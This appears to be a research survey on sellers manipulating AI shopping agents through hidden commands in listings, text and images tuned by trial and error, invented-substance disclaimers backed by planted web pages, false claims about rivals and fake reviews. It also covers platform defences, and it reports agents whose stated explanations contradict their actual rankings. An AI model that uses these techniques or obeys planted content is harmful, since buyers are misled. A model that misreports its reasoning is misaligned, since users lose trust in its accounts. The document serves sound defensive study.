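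These manipulations had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also resistant to most of them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to a command presented as an emergency. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, commands often diverted all payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and popularity claims also increased its payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

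Sonnet 4.5 resisted fake awards, which seems to conflict with the success of false claims against the newer Sonnet 5. The results probably differ because Bansal and colleagues wrote one text for each tactic and did not revise it, while the attacking model in SIREN had 20 tries. In the trials that covered all 23 techniques, the rate of moving a business to first place with Sonnet 5 was 0% on the first try and 26% within 20 tries.

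In this market, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lying. Customers' agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found no other factor with such a large effect. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer hardly compares descriptions.

### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Secure payment systems do not prevent this kind of manipulation. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases that agents make on a person's behalf. AP2 divides a purchase into three digital records, which the user approves and signs:

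- The intent mandate states what the user wants.
- The cart mandate lists the chosen item, its price and the delivery terms.
- The payment mandate authorises the transfer.

Each signature proves that the user approved the record and that nobody has changed it since. Debi and colleagues built a working version with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. A dishonest merchant controlled only its own product description and hid a command to the shopping agent there.

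The merchant's shoes ranked first in all 10 trials with the command and in none of the 10 without it. In six of the trials with the command, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the shoes partly matched the request, so the command's influence is less certain. The signatures remained valid because the command affected the choice before anything was signed.

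The user still had to approve the cart, so the test shows a manipulated ranking, not an unwanted purchase. It also covers only one request, and ten successes in ten trials would not be unusual even if the true rate were about 75%. But the weakness doesn't depend on the exact rate, because a signature covers only the terms the user approved.

### Text tuned by trial and error

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report some of the highest success rates for text that a seller could add to a listing. They collected 200 products in each of 15 categories, along with the top ten Amazon search results for each product. They then tried to move the last of the ten results to first place by adding text to its entry. Their method, called CORE, looks for the text T that minimises this quantity:

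loss(T) = −log p(desired ranking | request, candidates, T)

Here p is the probability that the model produces the desired ranking after reading the request and the candidates' entries, including T. As p rises from 1% to 80%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.2.

A seller can't calculate p for a commercial model, so CORE offers two substitutes. In one, a small open model imitates the commercial model's rankings, and a program adjusts a string of characters over 2,000 steps to reduce the loss on that small model. In the other, an AI model writes an argument for the desired ranking, adds it to the product's entry, checks how the commercial model ranks the products and revises the argument. The argument can be written as a comparison or as a customer's account of buying the product.

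Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. Without added text, the last product in the search results never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order of the results. The most effective kind of text put it first in 80.3% of trials and in the top five in 91.4%. Comparisons worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, while reviews worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. Character strings were less effective.

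CORE's gains are far larger than the modest ones in E-GEO, where Bagga and colleagues' rewriting model did not see the user's request and was told to keep to the facts. CORE adapted each text to one request, one set of nine rivals and the model that later judged it. A real seller faces many requests and a changing set of rivals, so its results would probably be closer to E-GEO's.

*How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a University of Illinois guide to using CORE, describes the published rates as upper reference points from a controlled study and tells sellers to keep their additions truthful. That advice is hard to follow with the review-style text, because a seller who poses as a satisfied customer misleads the reader even if every specification is correct.

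Tuned edits often keep working in new sessions. When Caville and colleagues replayed their 62 successful edits, the business came first in 93.6% of replays with Haiku 4.5 and 58.3% with Sonnet 5. Edits tuned on Haiku worked on Sonnet in only about a fifth of replays. For the one request that the researchers could test in both directions, edits tuned on Sonnet worked on Haiku every time. A seller who doesn't know which agent will read its page may therefore do best to tune its text on the strongest model available.

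### Altered photographs

Many agents also look at product photographs, which a seller can alter in ways that affect a model more than a person. In one method, an attacker with full access to a model calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the chance of the desired choice. Thousands of these tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the model, although the photograph looks the same to a person. Qian and Kang altered photographs this way, which is why their attacks succeeded far more often with full access to the model than without it.

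Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, change what the picture suggests instead. Their method uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. If a phrase describes a picture well, the two embeddings point in similar directions. The attacker picks a flattering phrase, such as "premium quality", and a program adjusts the picture's embedding to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

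loss = λ₁ · D + λ₂ · (1 − cos(e, t)) + λ₃ · F

- D measures how different the new picture looks from the original.
- cos(e, t) measures how closely the picture's embedding e matches the phrase's embedding t, with 1 as a perfect match.
- F measures how much the picture has lost of the features that make it distinctive, such as its colour or structure.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts.

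An image generator then turns the adjusted embedding back into a picture. The program shows this picture to the agent's model alongside the rivals' pictures, records how often the model picks it, and tries again if the rate is too low.

Kang and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on three open models, LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B. But they count an attack as successful if the model picks the altered picture from a set of four in more than 25% of trials, the rate expected by chance. The success rate stayed high when they raised this threshold, so many of the pictures were chosen more often than that. They also started with deliberately unattractive pictures, which have more room for improvement than a seller's usual photograph.

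A real seller could meet some of the conditions for these attacks. Its rivals' photographs are public, and it can run open models on its own computers. It could not easily meet the others:

| What the attacker needs | Pixel changes (Qian and Kang) | TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the agent's model | Full access for the highest success rate | Up to 2,000 test choices per picture |
| Knowledge of the page | The agent's screenshot, or a layout stable enough to predict it | None, because the test shuffles the pictures |
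| Knowledge of the rivals | One competing item | The exact pictures that will appear beside its own |

The TRAP tests also leave out most of what a shopping agent considers, including prices, ratings and descriptions. The researchers only asked the models to choose between everyday photographs from a public collection. An agent looking for a backpack under $150 has stronger reasons to prefer one bag to another, and these would probably reduce the effect of a more luxurious-looking picture. The image generator also redraws the product, so the bag that arrives may not match the altered picture. A buyer could notice this and return the bag, whereas buyers can't see the pixel changes.

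## Claims against rivals and evidence planted elsewhere on the web

An agent picks one offer over others, so a seller can also win by making rival offers look worse. The seller can make a false statement about a competitor in its own listing. It can also put persuasive text on review sites or other web pages, where an agent may mistake it for independent evidence.

### A true disclaimer about an invented substance

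The attack that Davidson and colleagues published in October 2026 combines a listing with pages planted elsewhere on the web. Suppose a listing says that a running shirt contains no "blizyester". The claim is true, because the researchers made the word up. An agent that doesn't recognise the word searches the web for it and finds the planted pages, which link blizyester to dementia. It then recommends the shirt with the disclaimer and rates the others lower, though their listings never mention blizyester.

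Evidence that the substance is dangerous would not by itself give the agent a reason to avoid those other shirts. The planted texts in the experiment therefore also falsely claimed that reputable manufacturers already label their products as free of the substance, and that a product without the label might still contain it.

Davidson and colleagues call this an on-policy attack. A model's policy is the way it has learned to respond, and most attacks try to push the model off the policy its developer intended, for example by getting it to obey a command on a web page. An on-policy attack triggers behaviour that the developer wanted. This one combines three trained behaviours:

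- **Openness to unknown concepts.** The world changes after a model's training ends, so developers want it to accept that an unfamiliar term may be real.
- **Caution about harm.** Developers train models to steer users away from danger.
- **Decisiveness.** Users want a clear recommendation, so developers reward models for giving one instead of hedging.

The attack needs an invented term because models have already learned which real substances are harmless, and a disclaimer about a notorious poison such as mercury would look strange in most listings. The researchers did not test whether the three behaviours come from safety training or from the text used in earlier training.

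### The ranking experiment

Davidson and colleagues sampled 100 real listings in each of four categories: beauty products, supplements, jobs for Android developers, and holiday rentals in Amsterdam. They invented ingredients for the products and official-sounding clauses for the jobs and rentals. In each trial, a model ranked seven listings, and the middle one carried the disclaimer. Each model completed 250 trials per category and condition, covering every combination of five invented terms, five planted texts and ten samples of listings.

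They tested eight closed models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four companies: Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite, and Grok 4.3 and 4.1 Fast. The main measure was the top-two rate, which would be 28.6% if a model ranked seven listings at random. The next table averages this rate across the models.

| Category | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer, and a search returns the planted text | Disclaimer, and the user's message opens with the planted text |
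|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The disclaimer alone made little difference to most models, so the first column is close to the rate without an attack. The last column is an upper limit, because a seller can't write in the user's message. The middle column shows the actual attack, which raised the rate by an average of 5 to 17 percentage points over the disclaimer alone. The 5-point gain for rentals is within the margin of error.

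Models differed widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. In one rental trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the most expensive home from sixth place to first and repeated the planted story as "research". The two GPT models, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly resisted the search version, and some ranked the listing lower than before. For supplements and beauty products, the GPT models often dropped a listing that would otherwise have made the top two. A seller whose product already ranks well therefore risks losing that position by adding the disclaimer.

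Davidson and colleagues suggest that resistant models have learned to give search results less weight than the user's words. These models may not have recognised the trick, however. In 50% to 66% of their answers about products, and nearly all of those about jobs and rentals, the GPT models didn't mention the disclaimer. When they did, they often treated it as clumsy writing.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still vulnerable at high reasoning effort, and the attack's effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro grew for supplements. The attack also worked in lists of three and twenty offers.

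### Whether the agent looks up the term

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a search tool and recorded whether their first query mentioned the invented term. Of each company's two models, the stronger one searched for the term more often, and more reasoning effort generally raised the rate. Both Claude models searched for it frequently in every category. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the planted text steered most, were therefore among the most likely to search for the term.

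Davidson and colleagues call their search rates lower bounds, because they allowed only one query and a model could use it to look up something else, such as a real product's name. But they also asked the agent to help the buyer make a safe decision and to take whatever steps it needed to be confident about the ingredients, which may have raised the rates. An agent asked for a nice shampoo may be less thorough.

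An unsuccessful search does the seller little harm. When the search tool returned nothing, most models ranked the listing about where they would have without the disclaimer, though GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 ranked beauty products somewhat lower.

### Telling invented terms from new ones

Models can often spot the fabrication when asked. When shown only the disclaimer and asked whether the term was real, most models called it fake in 62% to 95% of trials. Seven of the eight called the planted text fake at least 98% of the time. But they rarely raised the issue while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, yet it described the material as manipulation in at most 10% of its answers after a search. Part of this gap probably arises because asking whether something is real invites suspicion.

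An obvious remedy would be to tell agents to distrust terms they don't know. To see what that would cost, Davidson and colleagues collected real ingredients and laws from three periods, 25 per category and period. They had each model score how real every name seemed, without searching, and compared these scores with those for the invented terms. The comparison uses a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real term scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting as half:

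AUC = P(real score > invented score) + ½ P(real score = invented score)

If three real terms score 8, 6 and 3, and two invented ones score 5 and 2, there are six pairs of one real and one invented term. The real term scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing.

The models scored between 0.98 and 1 for long-established terms, and between 0.66 and 0.93 for terms that first appeared in 2023. For terms that appeared from February 2026 onwards, after every model's reported training cutoff, they scored only 0.56 to 0.71. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 0.56, which means it rated the real term higher in about 56 of 100 pairs. An agent that dismissed unfamiliar names would therefore also dismiss many genuine new ingredients and laws. It could still judge pages by who published them, which this test did not cover.

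### Explanations that contradict the ranking

The researchers also asked the models to explain their rankings. In about 30% of the cases where an explanation mentioned the invented term, the listing had not moved in the direction the explanation implied. Claude Opus 4.8 once identified the search result as fabricated, named the listing it was meant to help and said it would disregard the result, but the listing still rose from fifth place to second.

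Some of these mismatches may be chance, since a model can rank the same list slightly differently each time. Even so, a user can't rely on the explanation to tell whether the attack worked. Evidence inside the listings didn't always help either. The beauty products came with full ingredient lists, and in one answer Claude Opus 4.8 correctly noted that none of the seven contained the invented substance, but it still counted the disclaimer as a meaningful reassurance.

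The disclaimer can also backfire when a model treats the invented claim as real. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite moved one supplement from fifth place to last on the grounds that mentioning a dangerous substance would alarm buyers. With rentals, some models mistook the invented clause for a protection for tenants, so they treated a home being "not subject to" it as a drawback. Five of the eight models made this mistake in 18% to 36% of their answers.

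### What a real attack would still have to achieve

Davidson and colleagues did not test any live listings, and their simulated search returned only the planted text. A real search engine might mix it with other results. One invented ingredient was a variant of retinoid, a real family of skincare ingredients, so a search could also return genuine pages about retinoids.

Other limits of the experiment may make the attack look weaker than it is. The researchers didn't tune the planted texts, and capable models sometimes recognised them as test material. A determined seller could write more believable ones. Doing so would break no rule written specifically to protect AI agents on any of the 15 platforms surveyed. But rivals could cancel the disclaimer's advantage by copying it.

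### A false claim about a rival's product

A seller can also use its own listing to lie about a competitor, without planting pages elsewhere. Louck and colleagues tested this in *Standing, Not Truth*, mostly with software packages that a coding agent chooses from a public catalogue. In one example, the honest package had 69 times as many weekly downloads as the other package, and its latest release was 14 months newer. The agent still installed the other package, whose description included one false sentence claiming that the honest package had been frozen and that this one was its maintained successor.

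The researchers built 30 pairs like this and tested each with three levels of evidence favouring the honest package. With the false sentence, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 66. Without it, neither model ever chose that package.

In a wider test on thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions. The success rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo, and more capable models were not reliably safer. When agents had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 requested the attacker's package in none of 72 trials, and Claude Opus 5 requested it in 43.

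Telling the model who wrote the claim didn't make the attack less effective. The researchers labelled every description as a statement by its own publisher, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still chose the attacker's package in all 72 trials. It repeated the label but then treated the claim as true. Adding a valid digital signature to the attacker's package also made little difference, and the model chose that package in 69 of 72 trials. In half of the replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature only confirms who published the package.

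The attack works only if the claim reaches the agent and bears on the criterion the agent uses to decide. The second condition helps explain why the results for shops vary so much. When Louck and colleagues told an agent to choose products by their displayed star rating, false claims about a rival changed at most 6.8% of choices. Some of those claims disputed what the rating meant, but the agent could still read the number.

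Claims about availability are harder to check. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), a study of agent payments, tested claims that the cheaper matching item had been discontinued and that the more expensive item was its successor. A single claim of this kind switched the agent to the more expensive item in 73.3% of cases. As in the test with basketball shoes, the purchases passed the payment system's signature checks.

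The researchers ran these scenarios on gpt-oss-120b, the model from the star-rating test, to find out whether the model or the task explained the gap between 6.8% and 73.3%. The claim changed 39 of 75 choices, or 52%, so most of the gap seems to come from the task. A rival's claim that the backpack has been discontinued is probably more dangerous than a claim that its 4.7-star rating is misleading.

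However, agents can still be misled when they have a figure to check. In the software test, the researchers told the agent to choose the package with the more recent date in its release field, but the attack still succeeded in 62.5% of trials. In one reply, the agent quoted both dates correctly and then installed the older package because its description called it the successor.

Sellers can also use numbers against a rival. In the tour-operator trial by Caville and colleagues, the edit that lifted the business to second place gave it an invented review count just above a named competitor's. This claim concerns a figure that the agent uses, but it does not dispute the competitor's count.

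### Fake reviews that invent a hazard

A seller can make similar accusations in someone else's name by posting fake reviews. In a study published in November 2026, Zendel and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of travel service, including diving centres, taxi drivers and food tours. For each kind, they wrote 50 requests and assembled a page of reviews, a quarter of them fake. The fake reviews contained no instructions to the model. They recommended an invented company and gave one of three reasons: a safety hazard at the established providers, an endorsement by an official body, or better service.

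The table shows how often each model named the invented company as its main or only recommendation.

| Model | Safety hazard | Better service | Official endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
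| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Unlike the other reviews, the hazard reviews work by getting the agent to rule out competitors and recommend what is left. On four of the six models, at least 97% of their successes came from answers that ruled out an established provider, compared with at most 28% for reviews about better service. Zendel and colleagues call this "voluntary servitude" because the agent serves the attacker by following its own safety judgement.

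To check whether safety mattered, the researchers replaced the safety hazards in the fake reviews with complaints about unethical conduct. The success rate fell from 60.4% to 8.2%, about the same as for reviews that only praised the invented company (6.8%). Without fake reviews, the agents chose it for 0.7% of requests. The researchers had written the hazards to be especially severe, with vulnerable victims and a cover-up, so some of the difference may come from the severity of the accusation.

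False claims of better service worked best on four of the six models. An invented hazard had a clear advantage only with Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted the other two approaches. That model was also among those that a story about harm could steer in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues. A warning may strongly affect a model even when ordinary sales talk does not.

Attackers can succeed even when fake reviews make up much less than a quarter of the page. On a page of 120 reviews for jeep tours, four fake reviews succeeded in 74% of trials and 32 in 78%. This test covered only two models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost always followed the fake reviews regardless of how many there were. Grok 4.3 followed them in 52% of trials with four fake reviews and 64% with 32.

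Zendel and colleagues also put a page with fake reviews online and asked four browser assistants for a recommendation, 20 times each. Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Brave's assistant chose the invented company every time, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real products read a live page. But each assistant was given the page, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would find it on its own.

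### How often agents reach pages that anyone can edit

The search method strongly affects whether an agent finds a fake review. Zendel and colleagues gave an agent nine or ten review pages per service, two of which contained fake reviews. A keyword search that returned five pages found at least one of those two for 98% of requests, and the attack succeeded for 50%. A search by meaning that returned three pages found one for only 5%, and the attack succeeded for 1%. Once the agent had read a page with a fake review, it generally chose the invented company about half to two-thirds of the time.

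Real searches draw on a far larger collection. Zendel and colleagues cite evidence from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) that research agents retrieve the same user-written page for up to 48% of the queries on one topic. These agents make many searches and write a report with sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran 176 questions on eleven topics through three open research agents. Pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. One YouTube video came up for all eleven questions in a product comparison.

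An attacker can use this repetition by adding a comment to a page that agents already read. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words to the search result for one page per topic. The altered result came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. For one agent, it came up in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the attacker's invented business or product in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs.

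Those rates come from agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and they vary by topic. In searches about weight-loss supplements, almost no user-written page came up repeatedly, so the attacker had no good target. Among commercial services, user-written pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's Deep Research. These figures may understate how much user-written text the services read, since they leave out pages that were read but not cited.

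A page's rank in the search results can matter as much as whether it appears at all. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved ten search results for each of 225 real products and replaced the real brand in some of them with an invented one. The two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases when they altered only the first result, but in 1% to 4% when they altered only a lower one. The first result was a user-written page for 52.4% of the questions, so the most influential result is often on a site where anyone can post.

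The rate ranged from 13.3% to 73.8% across twelve models when the top three results were altered. It averaged 82% for restaurants but only 23% for phones and computers, where the models already had information about the main brands. These figures probably overstate the effect of one new post, because the invented brand received the praise written for a real product and the page's existing rank.

People have already used such methods outside the laboratory. Luo and Chen describe a China Central Television programme, broadcast on 15 March 2026, about companies that plant fake reviews for money. These companies could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. Zhang and colleagues report that a Reddit community about medical supplements found that it was being targeted and changed its moderation.

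### Where each attack is likely to fail

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Where | Assumption most likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented substance (Davidson and colleagues) | A true disclaimer and a false story about harm | Its own listing, and other web pages | The agent searches for the term and finds the story |
| Claim about a rival (Louck and colleagues) | One false sentence | Its own listing | The claim bears on how the agent decides, and no visible figure settles it |
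| Invented hazard (Zendel and colleagues) | A few fake reviews | Public review pages, in other people's names | The agent retrieves the page |

The false sentence about a rival takes the least effort of the three, but it affects only the competitor it names, so the seller has to guess which offers the agent will compare. The disclaimer can hurt every offer that lacks it, and one set of fake reviews can work for every request in a category.

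The disclaimer needs the most steps to work. Suppose an agent searches for the invented substance in 60% of sessions and finds a planted page in half of those searches. The agent then sees the story in 30% of sessions, and the average gain of 17 percentage points for beauty products falls to about 5 points. A shopping agent that works inside one marketplace may never search the open web, in which case planted pages can't reach it. It would still be exposed to rivals' listings and fake reviews on the marketplace itself.

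## Platform content rules and what they take from the attacker

Platform content controls are the rules, automatic checks, field formats and penalties that a marketplace uses to limit what sellers publish. The marketplace can reject a listing, shorten it or punish its seller before an agent reads it. Whether these controls deter a dishonest seller depends on how much a misleading listing would earn.

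### What a misleading listing earns

This formula gives a rough estimate of the seller's gain:

gain = N × m × s × Δ − w − q × F

- N is the number of decisions in which an agent considers the listing.
- m is the seller's profit on one sale.
- s is the chance that the misleading content survives the platform's checks.
- Δ is the rise in selection share that the content causes.
- w is the cost of writing it.
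- q is the chance of a penalty, and F is what the penalty costs the seller.

Suppose AI agents consider a backpack 10,000 times, each sale earns the seller $8, and misleading text in the listing raises the share of times they choose it by 5 percentage points. If the platform never removes the text, the seller makes 500 extra sales and earns an extra $4,000 before costs. These numbers are illustrative, but a 5-point rise is realistic. In the ACES mock store, having an AI model rewrite a single title raised that share by 3 to 6 points on average, without any false claims.

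Each control acts on a different part of the formula:

| Control | Term | Illustrative change | What is left of the $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower placement in the marketplace's search | N | 10,000 decisions become 5,000 | $2,000 |
| Refunds for misdescribed goods | m | Average profit falls from $8 to $5 | $2,500 |
| Automatic check of the text | s | 10% of misleading text survives | $400 |
| Character limits and fixed fields | Δ | The rise falls from 5 points to 2 | $1,600 |
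| Manual review before publication | w | The seller spends $300 more on each attempt | $3,700 |
| Suspension of the account | q × F | 2% chance of losing $50,000 | $3,000 |

A filter or a character limit reduces the gain a seller can expect from misleading text but can't turn it into a loss. If the text would earn $4,000 and a filter removes it nine times out of ten, the seller still expects $400, and generating the text with AI costs almost nothing. Only a penalty or a substantial cost per attempt can make trying unprofitable.

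### What marketplaces forbid

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the listing policies of 15 platforms, five each for shopping, jobs and holiday rentals. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to find and label the relevant clauses, and two of the researchers spot-checked the labels against the policies.

| Sector | Requires truthful self-description | Bars false or denigrating claims about rivals | Bars search manipulation | Bars content built to steer an AI reader |
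|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jobs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Holiday rentals | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Amazon, eBay and TikTok Shop had all three older kinds of rule. Airbnb and Expedia had only the requirement that hosts describe their own offer truthfully. The survey covered only listing policies, so it could have missed a relevant rule elsewhere in a platform's terms. Consumer law may also forbid what a listing policy allows.

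Falsely claiming that the backpack fits a 16-inch laptop would break the rules on all 15 platforms, but falsely claiming that a rival's bag has been discontinued would break an explicit rule on only three.

Platform rules mostly don't cover commands to the agent. The clauses on search manipulation target hidden text, repeated keywords, irrelevant tags and wrong categories. They would cover a command in white text on a white background, but probably not the same command in plain view. The disclaimer about an invented substance breaks no rule on any of the 15 platforms, because it is visible and true. Leaving out the 15-inch laptop limit might also be allowed.

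### What search engines forbid

Search engines' rules now go further than marketplaces' rules. Google counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Its previous definition, quoted by Search Engine Land, mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. Google made the change on 15 May 2026 and described it as a clarification of existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

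Microsoft acted earlier, telling website owners in 2024 not to attempt prompt injection against the language models that Bing uses. It threatened to demote or delist sites that did, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. A later rewrite of the guidelines gives prompt injection and AI manipulation a full section. It also extends the keyword-stuffing rule to text designed to trigger citations or AI responses, Search Engine Journal reports. A site that breaks the guidelines may also become less eligible for grounding (use as a source for AI answers), according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

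These rules could weaken attacks that depend on outside pages, such as the invented story about a dangerous substance. If a search engine removes the story, fewer agents find it. But the rules don't apply to a listing that an agent reads inside a marketplace or receives through a product feed. A penalty from Google also doesn't change what an agent finds through a different search index.

### A rule against steering the AI reader

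Davidson and colleagues want marketplaces to adopt a similar rule, called instruction integrity. It would forbid commands to the agent, as well as content designed to make the agent look up and trust outside material that the seller expects it to find. They adapted the clause from work by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a security organisation that ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability in applications built on language models.

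The rule would be hard to enforce. A platform could find many commands by scanning the text, but a disclaimer about an invented ingredient looks like any other "free from" claim. To recognise the attack, the platform would have to test whether the listing makes agents search the web and then judge what they would find. Davidson and colleagues think testing every listing this way would be too expensive, so they suggest spot-checks. They also argue that the rule is useful even if enforcement is patchy, because it makes the seller responsible for the manipulation whether or not anyone catches it.

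Rare spot-checks would mainly deter sellers with a lot to lose. If a platform checks 2% of listings and recognises every violation, the penalty must be worth $200,000 to cancel a $4,000 gain. An established brand could lose that much from a suspension, but a seller who opened an account last month could not. A ban on trying to influence AI readers would also cover a seller who adds the size of a bag's laptop compartment because agents look for it, so moderators would need some way to tell this apart from manipulation.

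A rule on claims about rivals is easier to apply because the platform doesn't have to find out whether the claims are true. Louck and colleagues tested a check that removes sentences in which a publisher makes claims it isn't entitled to make about someone else's product. With the check, false claims about rivals succeeded in 10.3% of decisions, down from 50.7%. They measured side effects on two agents, where the removals changed 0.9% and 2.6% of honest selections. The check can't stop a seller from lying about its own product or telling the agent which criterion to use.

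### Detecting text that argues for the product

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, built a detector that a platform could run on each listing. A language model scores the text from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

- appeals to authority
- claims of popularity
- scarcity or urgency
- comparisons that run down rivals
- a narrative that leads the reader step by step to a verdict

The detector combines these into one score:

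S = max(A, b), where b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (M − 0.65) if M ≥ 0.65, and otherwise b = 0

A is a weighted average of the five scores, and M is the highest of them. The system flags a listing when S reaches 0.55. If the strongest device scores 0.8, b is 0.59 and the system flags the listing. If it scores 0.7, b is 0.53 and the listing usually passes. One forceful device is therefore enough for a flag, and the platform can tell the seller which device it was. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings of characters and for text that exaggerates its relevance to the request. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking.

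Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,152 texts from CORE, the method that tunes a listing's text by trial and error. The texts promoted products in 480 Amazon searches and web pages in 96 other searches. The detector caught 89.6% of the texts written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. The share of attacked items in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%.

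That is lower than the 17% that reached the top three with no attack. Some of the products with attack text would have ranked well without it, but they lost that position when the detector flagged them. A seller with a good product therefore risks its ranking by using such text.

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% can still produce many wrong flags, because honest listings usually far outnumber manipulated ones. Suppose a marketplace has a million listings and 10,000 of them contain text like CORE's. The detector would flag about 9,300 of these and about 11,900 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore want people to review the flags and want sellers to be able to appeal.

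A platform could instead paraphrase or shorten every listing. In a smaller test with 240 attacks on Amazon products, 48.7% of the attacked products reached the top three when there was no defence. This fell to 7.9% with paraphrasing, 5.0% when every description was cut to 500 characters, and 0.4% with the detector. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three and shortening pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

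A character limit would take away much of the effect of CORE's attacks, which are long. The median listing with an attack had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest listings. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, 17.5% to 19% of the attacked items reached the top three, compared with 51% for the full versions on the same searches. The detector then added little further protection, because the shortened attacks were too mild to trigger a flag and still succeeded in 15% to 19% of cases.

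The detector also misses text that doesn't argue. Yu and colleagues had an AI model write six kinds of short addition to a listing and tried each on 120 Amazon searches:

| Added text | Detected | Improved the product's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority | 100% | 19.2% |
| Fake popularity | 100% | 20.8% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| A gentle mix of persuasion | 25.8% | 21.7% |
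| Search terms stuffed into the text | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| A list of every conceivable use | 0.8% | 17.5% |

Stuffing search terms into the text improved the rank most often, but the detector missed three-quarters of these cases. In a separate test, it caught only 2.7% of listings with added statistics. A seller who knows how the detector works could therefore replace "experts agree this is the best bag" with an invented test result. The detector doesn't check whether claims are true, so a false laptop size stated in plain language would also pass.

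GPT-4o mini wrote the CORE attacks, ranked the items and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. Using GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results, but it belongs to the same model family. The system already runs at the company TopCited.ai, but the published figures all come from offline tests.

### Checking claims against records

A platform can also compare a listing with information that the seller doesn't control. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace where AI agents buy and sell. Sellers describe an item in free text, which the platform stores without interpreting. They also choose the item's condition from six fixed options, ranging from "brand new" to "for parts".

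In three markets of 100 agents each, the platform compared the title of every new listing with the seller's inventory. Over 30 simulated days, the agents tried 318 times to list an item they did not have. The check blocked 26 of these attempts, or 8%.

The condition field had a fixed format, which can keep out a sales pitch or a command but not a false answer. The platform did not compare the seller's answer with the item's recorded condition. In later runs, the researchers told 20 agents in each market to exploit other traders. These agents tried to overstate an item's condition 1,056 times, and 1,054 of the listings went live.

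Buyers could inspect some items before buying them, but the inspection returned a quality value stored with the listing. In 16,357 of 16,396 inspections, that value matched the condition the seller had stated. The platform also recorded 2,319 warnings that items did not match the inventory, but never showed buyers these warnings.

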